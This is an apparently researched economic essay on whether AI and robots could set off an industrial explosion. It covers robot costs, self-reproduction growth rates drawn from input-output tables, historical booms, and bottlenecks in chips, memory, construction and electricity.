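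Agility has little commercial experience to support its planned prices. In 2025, it had sales of $1.78 million and an operating loss of $140.2 million. Its robots have worked a little over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about as many hours as 32 full-time employees work in a year. Nobody yet knows whether the new Digit will last five years of heavy use. If it lasted only three, the cost to a buyer running it for two shifts would rise from $20 to about $27 an hour.

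Investors are nonetheless funding humanoid robots. Agility's Nasdaq listing in November 2026 raised about $465 million before expenses, according to *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026). The electronics manufacturer Foxconn led the largest part of the investment.

A humanoid is the right comparison for only some tasks. Epoch AI judged each task by whichever robot did it best, whether an arm, a wheeled platform or a drone. In a warehouse with flat floors, a wheeled robot may do more work for the money than one with legs. But a humanoid might fit into a building designed for people, which would save the cost of rebuilding, and one humanoid design might serve many customers.

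### The forty-year projection

Robot prices have been falling by about 3 percent a year. Anthropic projects that if this continues, the share of work for which robots are cost-competitive will take 40 years to grow from 0.3 percent to 10 percent.

If a robot's price falls 3 percent a year, after 40 years it will be about 30 percent of the original (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30). The projection therefore implies that robots need to become about 70 percent cheaper before they can compete for a tenth of the work. A job that costs five times as much to automate as to have a person do, such as the welder's, would take about 53 years to break even if the whole cost of automation fell at that rate.

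Small changes in the rate make a big difference over such a long period.

| Yearly fall in price | Years until robots are 70 percent cheaper |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 5% | 23 |
| 8% | 14 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 5 |

A fall of 8 percent a year would bring the 10 percent mark forward to around 2040. Anthropic's researchers also calculated a scenario in which progress speeds up. Nakamura stresses that the pace of adoption is still hard to predict.

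The 3 percent annual fall is a past trend, so it can't reflect what would happen if AI designed the robots or if factories made them by the million. It also measures only prices, whereas the cost of robot work depends on speed and supervision as well. In the invented example, doubling the robot's speed halves the cost of its work. A 3 percent annual fall in the whole cost would take 23 years to do the same. Running the robot at human speed, with one supervisor for 20 robots, cuts the cost by as much as about 35 years of such falls. An AI good enough to make this possible could deliver most of the 70 percent reduction with existing robots.

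This is the best argument against reading the 40 years as a forecast, but it applies to some work more than others. Where robots are expensive because they are slow or need watching, as in the example, better AI removes most of the extra cost. The robot that replaces the welder may be expensive because it needs lifting gear and something that can climb, and it would still need both however well AI controlled them.

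Cheaper hardware alone would also lower the total cost less than the projection seems to suggest. The purchase price is half of what a customer would pay for Digit over five years, so if it fell by 70 percent and nothing else changed, the five-year cost would fall by 35 percent.

The projection also assumes that wages stay fixed. If wages rose by 1 percent a year while robot prices fell by 3 percent, the projected time would fall from 40 years to about 30. AI could raise or lower wages, as it does in Körding and Marinescu's model.

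Suppose physical work becomes so scarce that its price doubles to $60 an hour. In the original example, the supervisor's cost also doubles, so an hour of human-equivalent robot work costs $41.33. The saving per hour rises from 67 cents to nearly $19. A severe shortage of physical workers would make many more robots worth buying, even if the robots didn't improve. The same mechanism drives automation in Restrepo's model.

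Low wages make robots less competitive. Where both workers and supervisors cost $5 an hour, the robot in the example still costs $19.33 per human-equivalent hour. Even the much better robot that works at human speed, with one supervisor for every 20 robots, costs almost $9. So robots that are cost-competitive in the United States might remain uneconomic for most work in Ghana or Laos for a long time.

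Price is only one obstacle. Robots still can't do about a quarter of physical work in any setting. Each year, they have become able to do about 2 percent of the remaining work, and at that pace it would take 34 years to halve what is left. But this trend, like the one for prices, mostly predates the general AI models that began to control robots well in 2026. Customers' preferences and regulation could slow adoption further, even for robots that are capable and cheap.

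### How many robots it would take

Cheap robots help employers only if enough are available. If all 160 million American workers worked full-time, the 46 percent of their hours spent on physical work would amount to about 74 million full-time jobs. Even on the generous assumption that robots like the one in the example could do all of this work, about 59 million of them would be needed. Each robot works 5,000 hours a year at half human speed, so it does 2,500 hours of human work, compared with 2,000 for a full-time employee.

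At $100,000 each, the robots would cost $5.9 trillion. Because they last only three years, the country would also have to replace nearly 20 million of them every year, at a cost of about $2 trillion.

The robots would need almost 30 million full-time supervisors, assuming one for every five robots and robots that run two and a half times as many hours a year as a person works. That would free only about 44 million of the 74 million workers to do something else. If the robots worked at human speed and each supervisor could oversee 20 of them, they would need fewer than 4 million supervisors.

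Suppose manufacturers build a million robots a year. In the fourth year, the robots from the first year wear out, so the stock never exceeds 3 million. Those robots would do the work of fewer than 4 million people, or about 5 percent of what is needed.

The result is very different if production grows. If output doubles every year, manufacturers build 1 million robots in the first year, 2 million in the second and 32 million in the sixth. At the end of the sixth year, the robots built in the last three years total 56 million, and the stock passes 59 million early in the seventh.

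| Yearly growth in robot production | When the stock reaches 59 million |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 25% | Year 16 |
| 50% | Year 10 |
| 100% | Year 7 |

Manufacturers might not want to keep doubling production until all 59 million robots are in place. After that, replacements would require only about 20 million a year, but factories in the seventh year would be turning out 64 million. Investors who expected this would stop expanding earlier. If production levelled off at 20 million a year, the stock would still reach 59 million late in the eighth year, so a more cautious expansion would cause only a short delay.

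The starting point matters more. A manufacturer that built 1,000 robots this year would have to double its output every year for ten years to reach a million a year. Agility's largest order gives an idea of one maker's current scale. A single customer has promised $300 million if the company meets certain milestones. At the planned revenue per robot, that would pay for about 560 to 750 Digits. Agility has several competitors, including Tesla, whose humanoid Optimus was still a prototype in June 2026, according to O'Brien.

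Better AI reduces the number of robots needed, but the time saved depends on how fast robots are produced. If every robot worked at human speed, 30 million would be enough. This would bring the date forward by only one year if output doubled every year. If output stayed at a million a year, the 3 million robots would do the work of 7.5 million people, which is twice as much as before but only a tenth of the total.

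A software update could also reach all existing robots within days, whereas each new robot needs a complete set of parts. If a humanoid has 30 motor-driven joints, 59 million humanoids need nearly 1.8 billion joints. A robot missing even one joint can't leave the factory, so the supplier that expands most slowly would limit how fast robot production could grow, unless engineers found a design that needed less of the scarce part. The finished robots would also need electricity.

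If robots only replaced today's workers, the economy would not produce more. Adding 59 million robots while everybody stayed in their jobs would double the amount of physical labour, but the robots and workers would also need more tools, buildings and materials. Doubling it again would take about 118 million more robots if no more people were available. How long this would take depends mainly on whether robot production can keep doubling, and therefore on how quickly factories, mines and suppliers can expand together.

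## How fast factories can build more factories

A car maker that wants to double its output needs a second factory and a second workforce, but factories can't make workers. If robots could do all the physical work, factories could make the workforce too. The economy could then put its output into making more of everything needed for production, and growth would be limited by how fast machines and buildings could be used to make more machines and buildings.

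### An economy with one good

Imagine an economy that makes only machines, which make more machines without any people. A stock of machines worth $1.50 makes $1 worth of new machines a year, and 6 percent of the stock wears out each year. Each dollar's worth of machines therefore makes about 67 cents' worth a year, of which 6 cents' worth replaces the ones that wear out. The growth rate is

1/1.5 − 0.06 = 0.61 a year,

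so the stock doubles in 0.69/0.61 = 1.1 years. This is the economy's *self-reproduction rate*, the fastest rate at which its machines and buildings could grow if all output went into making more of them. Economists call it the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to calculate it for an economy with many goods.

If people consumed half of the output, growth would fall to 0.5/1.5 − 0.06 = 0.27 a year, and doubling would take about two and a half years. If they consumed four-fifths, roughly as Americans do now, growth would be about 0.07 a year, and doubling would take more than nine years. Growth falls by a larger proportion than reinvestment because wear stays at 0.06 a year however much people consume.

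Delays also matter. Suppose a new machine takes a year to start working. The machines that come into use today were then made by last year's smaller stock. If the stock grows at rate *g* and the delay is *T* years, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT), so

g = e^(−gT)/1.5 − 0.06.

For a delay of one year, this gives *g* = 0.39 and a doubling time of 1.8 years.

If AI doubled the output of every machine, growth without a delay would rise from 0.61 to 1.27 a year. With a one-year delay, it would rise only from 0.39 to 0.64. Delays therefore reduce growth more when machines are more productive.

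### Nearly four hundred industries

A real economy needs steel to make machines and machines to make steel. Suppose that making $1 worth of machines a year requires $1 worth of machines and uses up 50 cents' worth of steel, and that making $1 worth of steel a year requires $2 worth of machines. Each dollar of yearly machine output then needs $2 worth of machines, half in the machine factory and half in the steel mill. If nothing wears out, this economy can grow by 50 percent a year. If the mill needed twice as much machinery, the economy could grow by only 33 percent a year.

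Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for the United States. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, used government input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Other data show how much equipment and building each industry holds and how fast these wear out. The condition for balanced growth is

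x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *A* contains the goods used up per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the stock of machines and buildings required. There is one growth rate *g* at which the equation balances with every industry producing something, and it is the fastest the economy can sustain. With a single good, *A* is 0, *D* is 0.09 and *B* is 1.5, which gives 0.61 again.

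The US result is also 0.61 a year if labour is free and factories keep their present hours. Binder's main case is "emergency" operation, in which every plant runs day and night, as in a war. Plants stop only for maintenance and similar needs, and the rate is 0.85. It would be 1.38 if no plant ever stopped, but machines have to cool and cutting tools wear out. The next table starts from emergency operation and adds one obstacle at a time.

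| Obstacles included | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour, all output reinvested) | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing in place of workers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Replacing workers costs little in this calculation because Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot can do the work of about four full-time employees. The main difficulty is that no robot on sale can do that much work, not the price, since the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate in the second row would be 0.46, a doubling in a year and a half.

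The computing requirement is less certain. Binder assumes that one server with eight AI chips can replace 130 workers, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power that has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. If the brain's computing power were a hundred times the central estimate, replacing one worker would take about $330,000 worth of data centre, the price of 11 robots. In a comment under *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, Binder grants that growth could be much slower if AI needed a thousand times more computing, but expects falling costs to solve this before long.

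Metal supply would hardly slow growth. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy would require mining roughly as much again as in all of history. Miners would have to use ore with about 0.37 percent copper, down from about 0.5 percent today, which means digging up about a third more rock per tonne of metal. Binder estimates that poorer ores of all kinds would reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil.

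The third row doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling, which Binder intends to also cover a switch away from fossil fuels. This probably allows too little for the switch. In a separate calculation, Binder gets growth of 0.45 a year before delays and consumption for an economy powered by solar panels with four-hour batteries, and 0.50 for one powered by nuclear, compared with 0.70 at the same stage in the table. If delays and consumption reduced the solar figure by the same proportions as in the table, growth would be about 0.2 a year and a doubling would take a little over three years.

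Construction delays slow growth less than their length suggests, because builders spend the money gradually and the average dollar is tied up for only about half the construction time. The 25.6 months that Körding and Marinescu cite for large manufacturing projects would mean an average wait of about 13 months. With a one-year wait for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, the rate in the second row falls from 0.79 to 0.59. So even today's construction times would allow a doubling in well under two years if machines did all the work.

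The result for consumption depends on how much of their output people and governments reinvest. Binder's 0.32 comes from a standard economic model that weighs consumption now against faster growth later, and it implies that a little over half of output goes into growth. Rival firms or countries might reinvest more, because any that reinvested less would soon be much smaller than the others.

The estimate doesn't depend on anything specific to the United States. Assuming free labour, a coarser version of the calculation for the sixteen OECD countries with usable data gives estimates ranging from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France.

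### From today's economy to heavy industry

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Today's economy has far too many shops, offices and restaurants to match that mix, and far too few machinery factories. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent now, and construction almost 20 percent, compared with 5 percent.

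In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder calculates how quickly industries would grow if machines could do all work from the first day and people kept consuming as much as they do now. Output of machinery and metals would double within months because it starts so low. Utilities, mainly electricity, would grow the slowest of the industries that matter because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else uses energy.

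| Conditions | Utilities double | Utilities quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Present working hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Emergency operation | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Emergency operation, half-year delay, 50% of output saved | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Emergency operation, one-year delay, 30% of output saved | 6.7 years | Over 10 years |

The first doubling is slow because the economy must build the industries that make machines. After that, growth approaches the rates in the previous table. Saving more than about 70 percent of output doesn't help, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. Much of the surplus is housing, which is little use for making steel, and people still need most of the rest.

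The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with Epoch AI's study of robot supply chains, which found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

These times are somewhat optimistic about coordination, because the model assumes that a planner directs all investment and knows in advance which industries will run short. Real investors would sometimes build the wrong factories, or wait to see whether the robots worked. Binder also acknowledges that the start could be slow, before investors redirect their money and while builders are still learning to use robots.

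*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), written for a popular audience, describes what the early years might look like. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and builders, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. Underused factories would raise production, and more people might work in them while the boom lasted. Households could therefore mainly notice higher prices, such as the cost of building a kitchen, even though very fast growth had begun.

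### Older factories and shorter-lived machines

The calculations so far assume the production methods of 2017, which engineers chose when labour was expensive. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* relaxes this assumption without adding any new technology. A factory without people needs no canteens, payroll departments or drivers' cabs. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner also become a better choice than machines that last thirty years, because an economy that doubles every year will have so many newer machines by then that the old ones hardly matter.

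If robots make labour cheap, some old production methods also become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 employed more workers per tonne than a modern one but needed less machinery, so the older mill becomes the better investment. Binder estimates that the self-reproduction rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because firms have replaced workers with equipment.

Combining such changes gives a rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling in four to eight months, if all output is reinvested. The lower end of this range is more believable. Removing what only human workers need raises growth to 0.88 a year, and Binder is more confident about this step than about any other. The higher figures require machines that nobody has designed, or mixing methods from five different years for the 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare. Builders would also have to match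 the fastest projects on record, with no wait for permits. Even then, concrete would need time to harden, and new chip factories would need time to reach good yields.

### People working under AI direction

Output could grow before there are many capable robots. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers.
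2. Robots and other machines replace those workers and build more machines without them.
3. Very small machines build other things, including copies of themselves.

In the first stage, a worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI can watch the job and give advice. With this help, an unemployed accountant might become a useful plumber's assistant fairly quickly. The AI could also coordinate many people on a complicated project and use the recordings to improve the whole factory. This stage requires no advances in robotics, so it could start as soon as AI is good enough at planning and explaining.

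Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from making each worker more productive, three from running firms better, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. They base the first two on how far the best workers and firms outperform the average.

A tenfold gain is probably too high an estimate. In the data that *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* uses, a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the productivity gap between plants comes from things AI could plausibly improve, such as management. In Körding and Marinescu's baseline, moving every worker into physical jobs raises physical output by about 70 percent. Multiplying factors of 1.5 for workers, 1.5 for firms and 1.7 for extra labour would give a gain of just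 under fourfold.

Machines also limit this stage. Running every American plant every hour of the week would only slightly more than double the output from each dollar of equipment, judging by the rise in Binder's growth rate from 0.61 to 1.38. Any larger gain would require more machines or much better use of them. A commenter on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* argues that the best workers may be many times better than the average, so the potential gain is larger than tenfold, but even those workers would need machines.

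The first stage could still matter a lot to the bottleneck argument. A fourfold gain would double physical output twice before robots replaced anyone, and much of the extra output could go into building robot factories. The gain would also depend on whether people accepted being watched and instructed all day.

### Doubling times of a year, then weeks

For the second stage, Forethought's researchers use two rough methods to estimate how long it would take to double the number of robots. One is based on American manufacturing, which produces about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of physical capital, so it could reproduce that capital in about two years. They think the gains from running factories round the clock would outweigh the cost of labour, and that better management by AI could shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

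The other method starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night. It does as much work as six labourers earning $40,000 a year each, so it pays for itself in five months. But that price is only possible if the robot's makers can use existing factories. If they also had to build new ones, the doubling would take one to two years, or perhaps a year after subtracting the design and office work that AI would do instead of people. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less because it depends on a robot that nobody can yet buy.

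They conclude in one place that the first doublings would take about a year and in another "a few years", which is the safer estimate. In a comment on the forum version, they acknowledge that their analysis assumes all output is reinvested, and that doublings would take five times as long if people kept consuming 80 percent of it. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

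Forethought's numbers and Binder's broadly agree, but they are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with the idea of comparing a factory's output with the value of its capital, and Davidson commented on Binder's work. The agreement mostly shows that people who apply the same reasoning to similar data get similar answers.

Growth might then accelerate as manufacturers gained experience. In many industries, the cost of a product halves after production doubles one to five times. Davidson and Hadshar expect a similar pattern for robots, and robots that cost half as much can reproduce twice as fast. They think the third stage, nanotechnology, could bring doubling times of days or weeks, partly because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also makes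 the case for weekly doublings.

This part of the argument is much weaker. Rats can turn food into more rats, but they can't make lathes or power lines, so their reproduction rate is weak evidence of how fast factories could build more factories. The learning-curve calculation also covers a billionfold increase in robot production, far beyond anything industry has experienced. With the most aggressive learning rate, it gives a doubling time of less than a second, which suggests that the trend can't hold over such a range. Energy also limits growth. If a solar panel takes a year to return the energy used to make it, an economy running only on such panels can't grow faster than about 100% a year.

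### Machines with one motion

Humanoid robots may be a poor way to make things in large numbers. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Toward deep automation* that factories already do most of their work with simpler machines that each repeat one movement very fast.

Suppose making a product takes 1,000 motions. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots that each make the whole product, or a line of 1,000 devices that each perform one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much per dollar.

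Such a line is worth building only for a product that sells in huge numbers, because designing a thousand special devices and making their parts is expensive. Drexler thinks AI will remove much of this cost. It could design the devices so that computer-controlled cutting machines and 3D printers can make their parts, and then write the instructions for those machines. Assembling the line would still need something like human eyes and hands, but only once, so people could do it if robots couldn't. On this view, robots' lack of dexterity matters less, because a well-designed line doesn't need dexterity in its daily operation.

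One early example is a Chinese company that makes a chess-playing robot. The robot's original arm would have raised the price to about $40,000. A company manager told the BBC that using AI in the engineering cut the cost to $1,000.

The thousandfold gain does not carry over to the economy as a whole. Factories already use lines like this for goods such as bottles and screws, so Binder's input-output tables already include much of the benefit. The additional gain would come from products that now sell in too few numbers to justify a special line. Drexler's argument also fits manufacturing much better than construction or repair, because every building site is different and each breakdown may be new and hard to reach. But it does weaken the assumption, common among both sceptics and enthusiasts, that factory automation must wait for robots with dexterous hands.

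### What past booms looked like

No country has grown as fast as these calculations suggest. The forum essay *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* gives two of the fastest examples. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2 percent a year at its peak, and China's electricity production grew by about 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. At either rate, the total doubles in a little over five years. Even after allowing for consumption, Binder's figure of 32 percent a year is more than twice as high.

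South Korea invested 30 to 40 percent of its output from the mid-1970s on, according to K-Developedia, an online archive of the country's development. In the one-good economy, reinvesting 35 percent would give growth of about 17 percent a year, not far above Korea's peak growth rate. The comparison is loose, because Korea could buy machines from abroad and may not have grown fastest while investing at that rate. But it suggests the simple formula is not wildly wrong about how fast people can build things when they invest heavily.

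Booms like Korea's tend to slow down. The economist Paul Krugman argued that growth based mainly on adding capital must run into diminishing returns, since each worker can use only so many machines. Robots would remove that limit. Korea's boom therefore supports the claim that investment can expand industry quickly, but we can't infer from it whether an economy that builds robots to do the work would keep accelerating.

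Some products have grown faster than any national economy. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. They grew this fast partly because each drew materials, workers and machinery from a much larger economy. If every industry tried to double at once, there would be no larger economy to draw from.

Wartime conversion was fast for a similar reason. In 1942, American car makers stopped making civilian cars and turned to tanks, military trucks and aircraft parts. They changed what existing factories and workers produced, which is much quicker than doubling the number of factories. Running plants day and night was the other wartime gain, and Binder's emergency benchmark includes it, which raises the growth rate by about 40 percent. The military later used the same method, based on input-output tables, to study how quickly industry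 could mobilise again. It took up the tables after the economist Wassily Leontief used them in 1945 to predict American steel needs for 1950 to within a few percent.

Binder's example of fast construction is Tesla's Shanghai car factory, "built in 168 days". Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* reports that Tesla took 168 working days, about six months, to get from permits to an electricity connection. Tesla broke ground in January 2019, according to *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*, a page from the local Lin-gang Special Area authorities. Caixin Global's *The Building of Tesla's Shanghai's Gigafactory* (2021) dates the factory's completion to about July, and trial production of whole cars had begun by 23 October. Tesla therefore took around nine months to get from the first digging to the first cars, which is the time that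 matters for growth.

Tesla repeated this speed with a battery factory across the road, starting construction on 23 May 2024 and trial production on 27 December, according to CarNewsChina's *Satellite images illustrate how Tesla completed Shanghai Megafactory in 7 months* (2025). The factory had a planned capacity of 10,000 large batteries a year.

The mix-up over working days hardly affects Binder's estimate. The table of obstacles includes an average wait of six months for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction, so Tesla's builders were faster than the calculation requires. The conditions in Shanghai are a better reason for caution, because Tesla got land, permits and loans from state-owned banks unusually quickly. An analyst told Bloomberg Businessweek that the pace was fast even for China. Tesla could also order equipment from suppliers that already had the capacity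 to make it.

### Missing workers, parts and know-how

Almost everything in these calculations depends on full automation. Binder says that if machines can do all the work, forecasts of slow growth are badly wrong, so anyone who makes such a forecast is implicitly predicting that machines won't be able to do some of it. A forum user who reposted an interview from Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables contain no information about whether robots will learn to do particular tasks, such as wiring a switchboard.

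Machines must learn only part of the economy's work, though. An economy that mainly builds factories needs construction, machining and assembly. Binder points out that this kind of growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. But several of the jobs it does need, such as connecting cables and assembling parts, are among those that robots do worst.

The argument may also hold without full automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Anthropic estimates that today's robots can't do about a quarter of physical work in any setting, which is 12 percent of all working hours. If AI did all the desk work and robots did all the physical work they can, the economy could grow about eightfold, or three doublings, before it ran out of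 people for the remaining 12 percent.

This reply deals well with the number of workers but less well with cost and skill. For much of the remaining 88 percent, robots either cost far more than people or work only in places designed for robots. The released workers would also need to live near the factories and be good at the jobs machines couldn't do, such as repairs in cramped spaces. Better instruction from AI would help them gain those skills, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage.

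Two commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* raise a different objection, about scarce parts. One suspects that advanced chips will be the main bottleneck, and the other points to the lithography machines that print them. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital required, so the economy could compensate for long delivery times by expanding the chip industry early, but concedes that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector and that the question needs more work.

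Input-output tables make cheap parts look unimportant because they assume that spending more on an industry produces proportionally more of its output. A part that makes up a thousandth of a robot's cost can still stop production if only one company makes it and needs three years to expand. Substitutes can relieve some shortages. Motors can use weaker magnets made without rare metals, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, although the motors and transformers get bigger. But manufacturers have to redesign their products first, and the tables don't include the time this takes.

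The tables also leave out know-how. Dan Wang argues in *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)* that any firm with enough money can buy the tools, but that blueprints are hard to follow without the experience that went into them. A new chip plant with the right machines may still produce mostly faulty chips for months. If much of this knowledge exists only in people's habits, an AI can't learn it just by reading.

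One reply is that an AI needs to learn a skill only once. Each new furnace needs another person with years of practice, but every copy of an AI could use what the first one learned. Recordings of AI-directed workers could also capture much that nobody has written down. Know-how would then be a much smaller obstacle for the hundredth factory than for the first. The initial months of trial and error would remain, because the plant limits how fast each trial can go.

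Permits could delay growth for longer than construction does. Binder assumes no regulatory delay in the higher growth rates, and the Shanghai factory shows how much quick approvals help. Binder argues that if some governments forbade an industrial explosion, factories would move to places that allowed them, and the countries that refused would fall behind. That is a reason to expect some country to go ahead eventually. It is less of a reason to expect fast growth, because a mine can't move to another country and a new industrial region needs ports, power lines and suppliers before it can grow.

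The last objection is about demand. A reader of Binder's first part asks who would buy a car every other day. During the build-out, most customers are other factories, but somebody must want the eventual products. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That leaves room for over three doublings before ordinary wants are satisfied, provided that poor people have the money to buy what the factories make, or someone gives it to them. After that, continued doubling would require new wants or motives such as an arms race, which another commenter considers limitless.

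## Electricity, chips and data centres

Copying an AI program costs almost nothing, but each running copy needs a chip, a building to house and cool the chip, and electricity. A shortage of chips or power could therefore limit the economy's supply of intelligence as well as its physical output. Binder conceded that the growth calculations might hide a bottleneck of this kind.

The supply chain starts with *logic* chips, which do the calculations. A factory prints their circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. Other factories make *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the logic chips running. *Advanced packaging* then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The finished chips go into servers, which go into a data centre. The data centre needs transformers and either a grid connection or its own power plant.

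The table shows how long it takes to add capacity at each point. The figure for data centres comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The others come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

| What is needed | Typical time |
|---|---|
| A large AI data centre | Under 2 years |
| A chip or memory factory | About 2 years |
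| A transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| A gas turbine | About 5 years |
| A grid connection | As long as 5 to 10 years in many places |

### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells its next generation in large numbers.

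Different components have been scarce at different times. Packaging ran short first, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In late 2024, four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) were using nearly all the advanced packaging capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates this step. TSMC expanded that capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, according to the industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. As packaging became easier to get, high-bandwidth memory became scarce.

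In 2025, the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. A designer that needs more logic can outbid phone and laptop makers for it. But hardly anyone else buys high-bandwidth memory, so more of it has to come from new production lines.

Demand for memory has risen partly because each new generation of chips needs more of it. Spencer and Singh report that the leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte of this memory also takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Some customers of SK Hynix, one of the three main suppliers, have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, including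 the machines that print the circuits.

The memory shortage will probably last until at least late 2027. Analysts think that until then, memory makers can supply enough memory each year for servers drawing at most about 25 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI expects the supply of advanced logic chips to become a more serious problem over the next few years, because AI chips are moving to newer production lines and will take up a larger share of their capacity.

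Chip factories also depend on helium, which cools their equipment and has no good substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until war damaged its plants in 2026. Chipmakers have kept producing by using up stocks and buying helium elsewhere.

The packaging shortage supports the view that industry can overcome a bottleneck by building more capacity. Packaging capacity doubled about every 11 months once customers were willing to pay for it. But the expansion revealed a shortage of another component, and Spencer and Singh still listed packaging as a bottleneck in 2026. The industry has managed growth of 2.5 times a year despite these shortages.

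### Construction

Epoch AI reports that the world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It also says companies are now building sites that draw a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), enough for around a million American homes.

Since 2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing has doubled every seven. These trends imply that computing per watt improves by about 40 percent a year, although record-breaking sites are only a rough guide to the whole industry. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the total capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months.

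Many data centre projects are in trouble. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) describes shortages of workers and gas turbines, and local opposition. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline for a data centre called Project Jupiter, and Oracle issued a legal notice to protect itself in case of delay or cancellation. Google stopped work on two sites in Finland after protests led to an environmental review. The shortage of turbines is a physical limit, but the blocked pipeline and the review are legal limits, which a government could remove if it wanted the data centres enough.

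Goldman Sachs estimates that builders may complete only half of planned capacity in the near term. The shortfall is less serious than that figure suggests, because first-time developers are behind almost half of the American projects and some of their plans may never have been realistic.

### Power

A data centre that takes two years to build may wait much longer for its grid connection. In principle, its owner could build wherever power is plentiful, because AI can do cognitive tasks remotely. But Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows that companies mostly build near cities. Of 21 large American sites under construction, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Spencer and Singh write that data centres are probably a major reason utilities in hotspots such as Texas and Virginia worry about having enough generating capacity.

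Fuller use of existing grid connections would help ease the electricity bottleneck. Spencer and Singh cite a study in which the largest companies' data centres used an average of 75 percent of their grid-connected capacity, and smaller shared ones used 57 percent. Grid operators could also connect new data centres sooner if the owners agreed to cut their electricity use when the grid was under strain.

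Some developers are instead planning their own gas-fired power plants, but gas turbines are in short supply. Companies in the United States ordered about 54 gigawatts of them in 2025, a little over 40 percent of the world total, which implies worldwide orders of roughly 130 gigawatts. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 gigawatts a year, so filling those orders would take them more than two years. Data centres are only part of the cause, since just a tenth of the American orders were directly for them.

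A private power plant also needs more generating capacity than its data centre uses. A gas turbine is out of service for 5 to 15 percent of the year, while data centre operators typically aim for no more than about five minutes a year without power. Spencer and Singh calculate that a one-gigawatt data centre therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines. It also needs batteries, because thousands of chips can start working at once. In one recorded case, demand jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, whereas a typical turbine takes about five minutes to reach full power.

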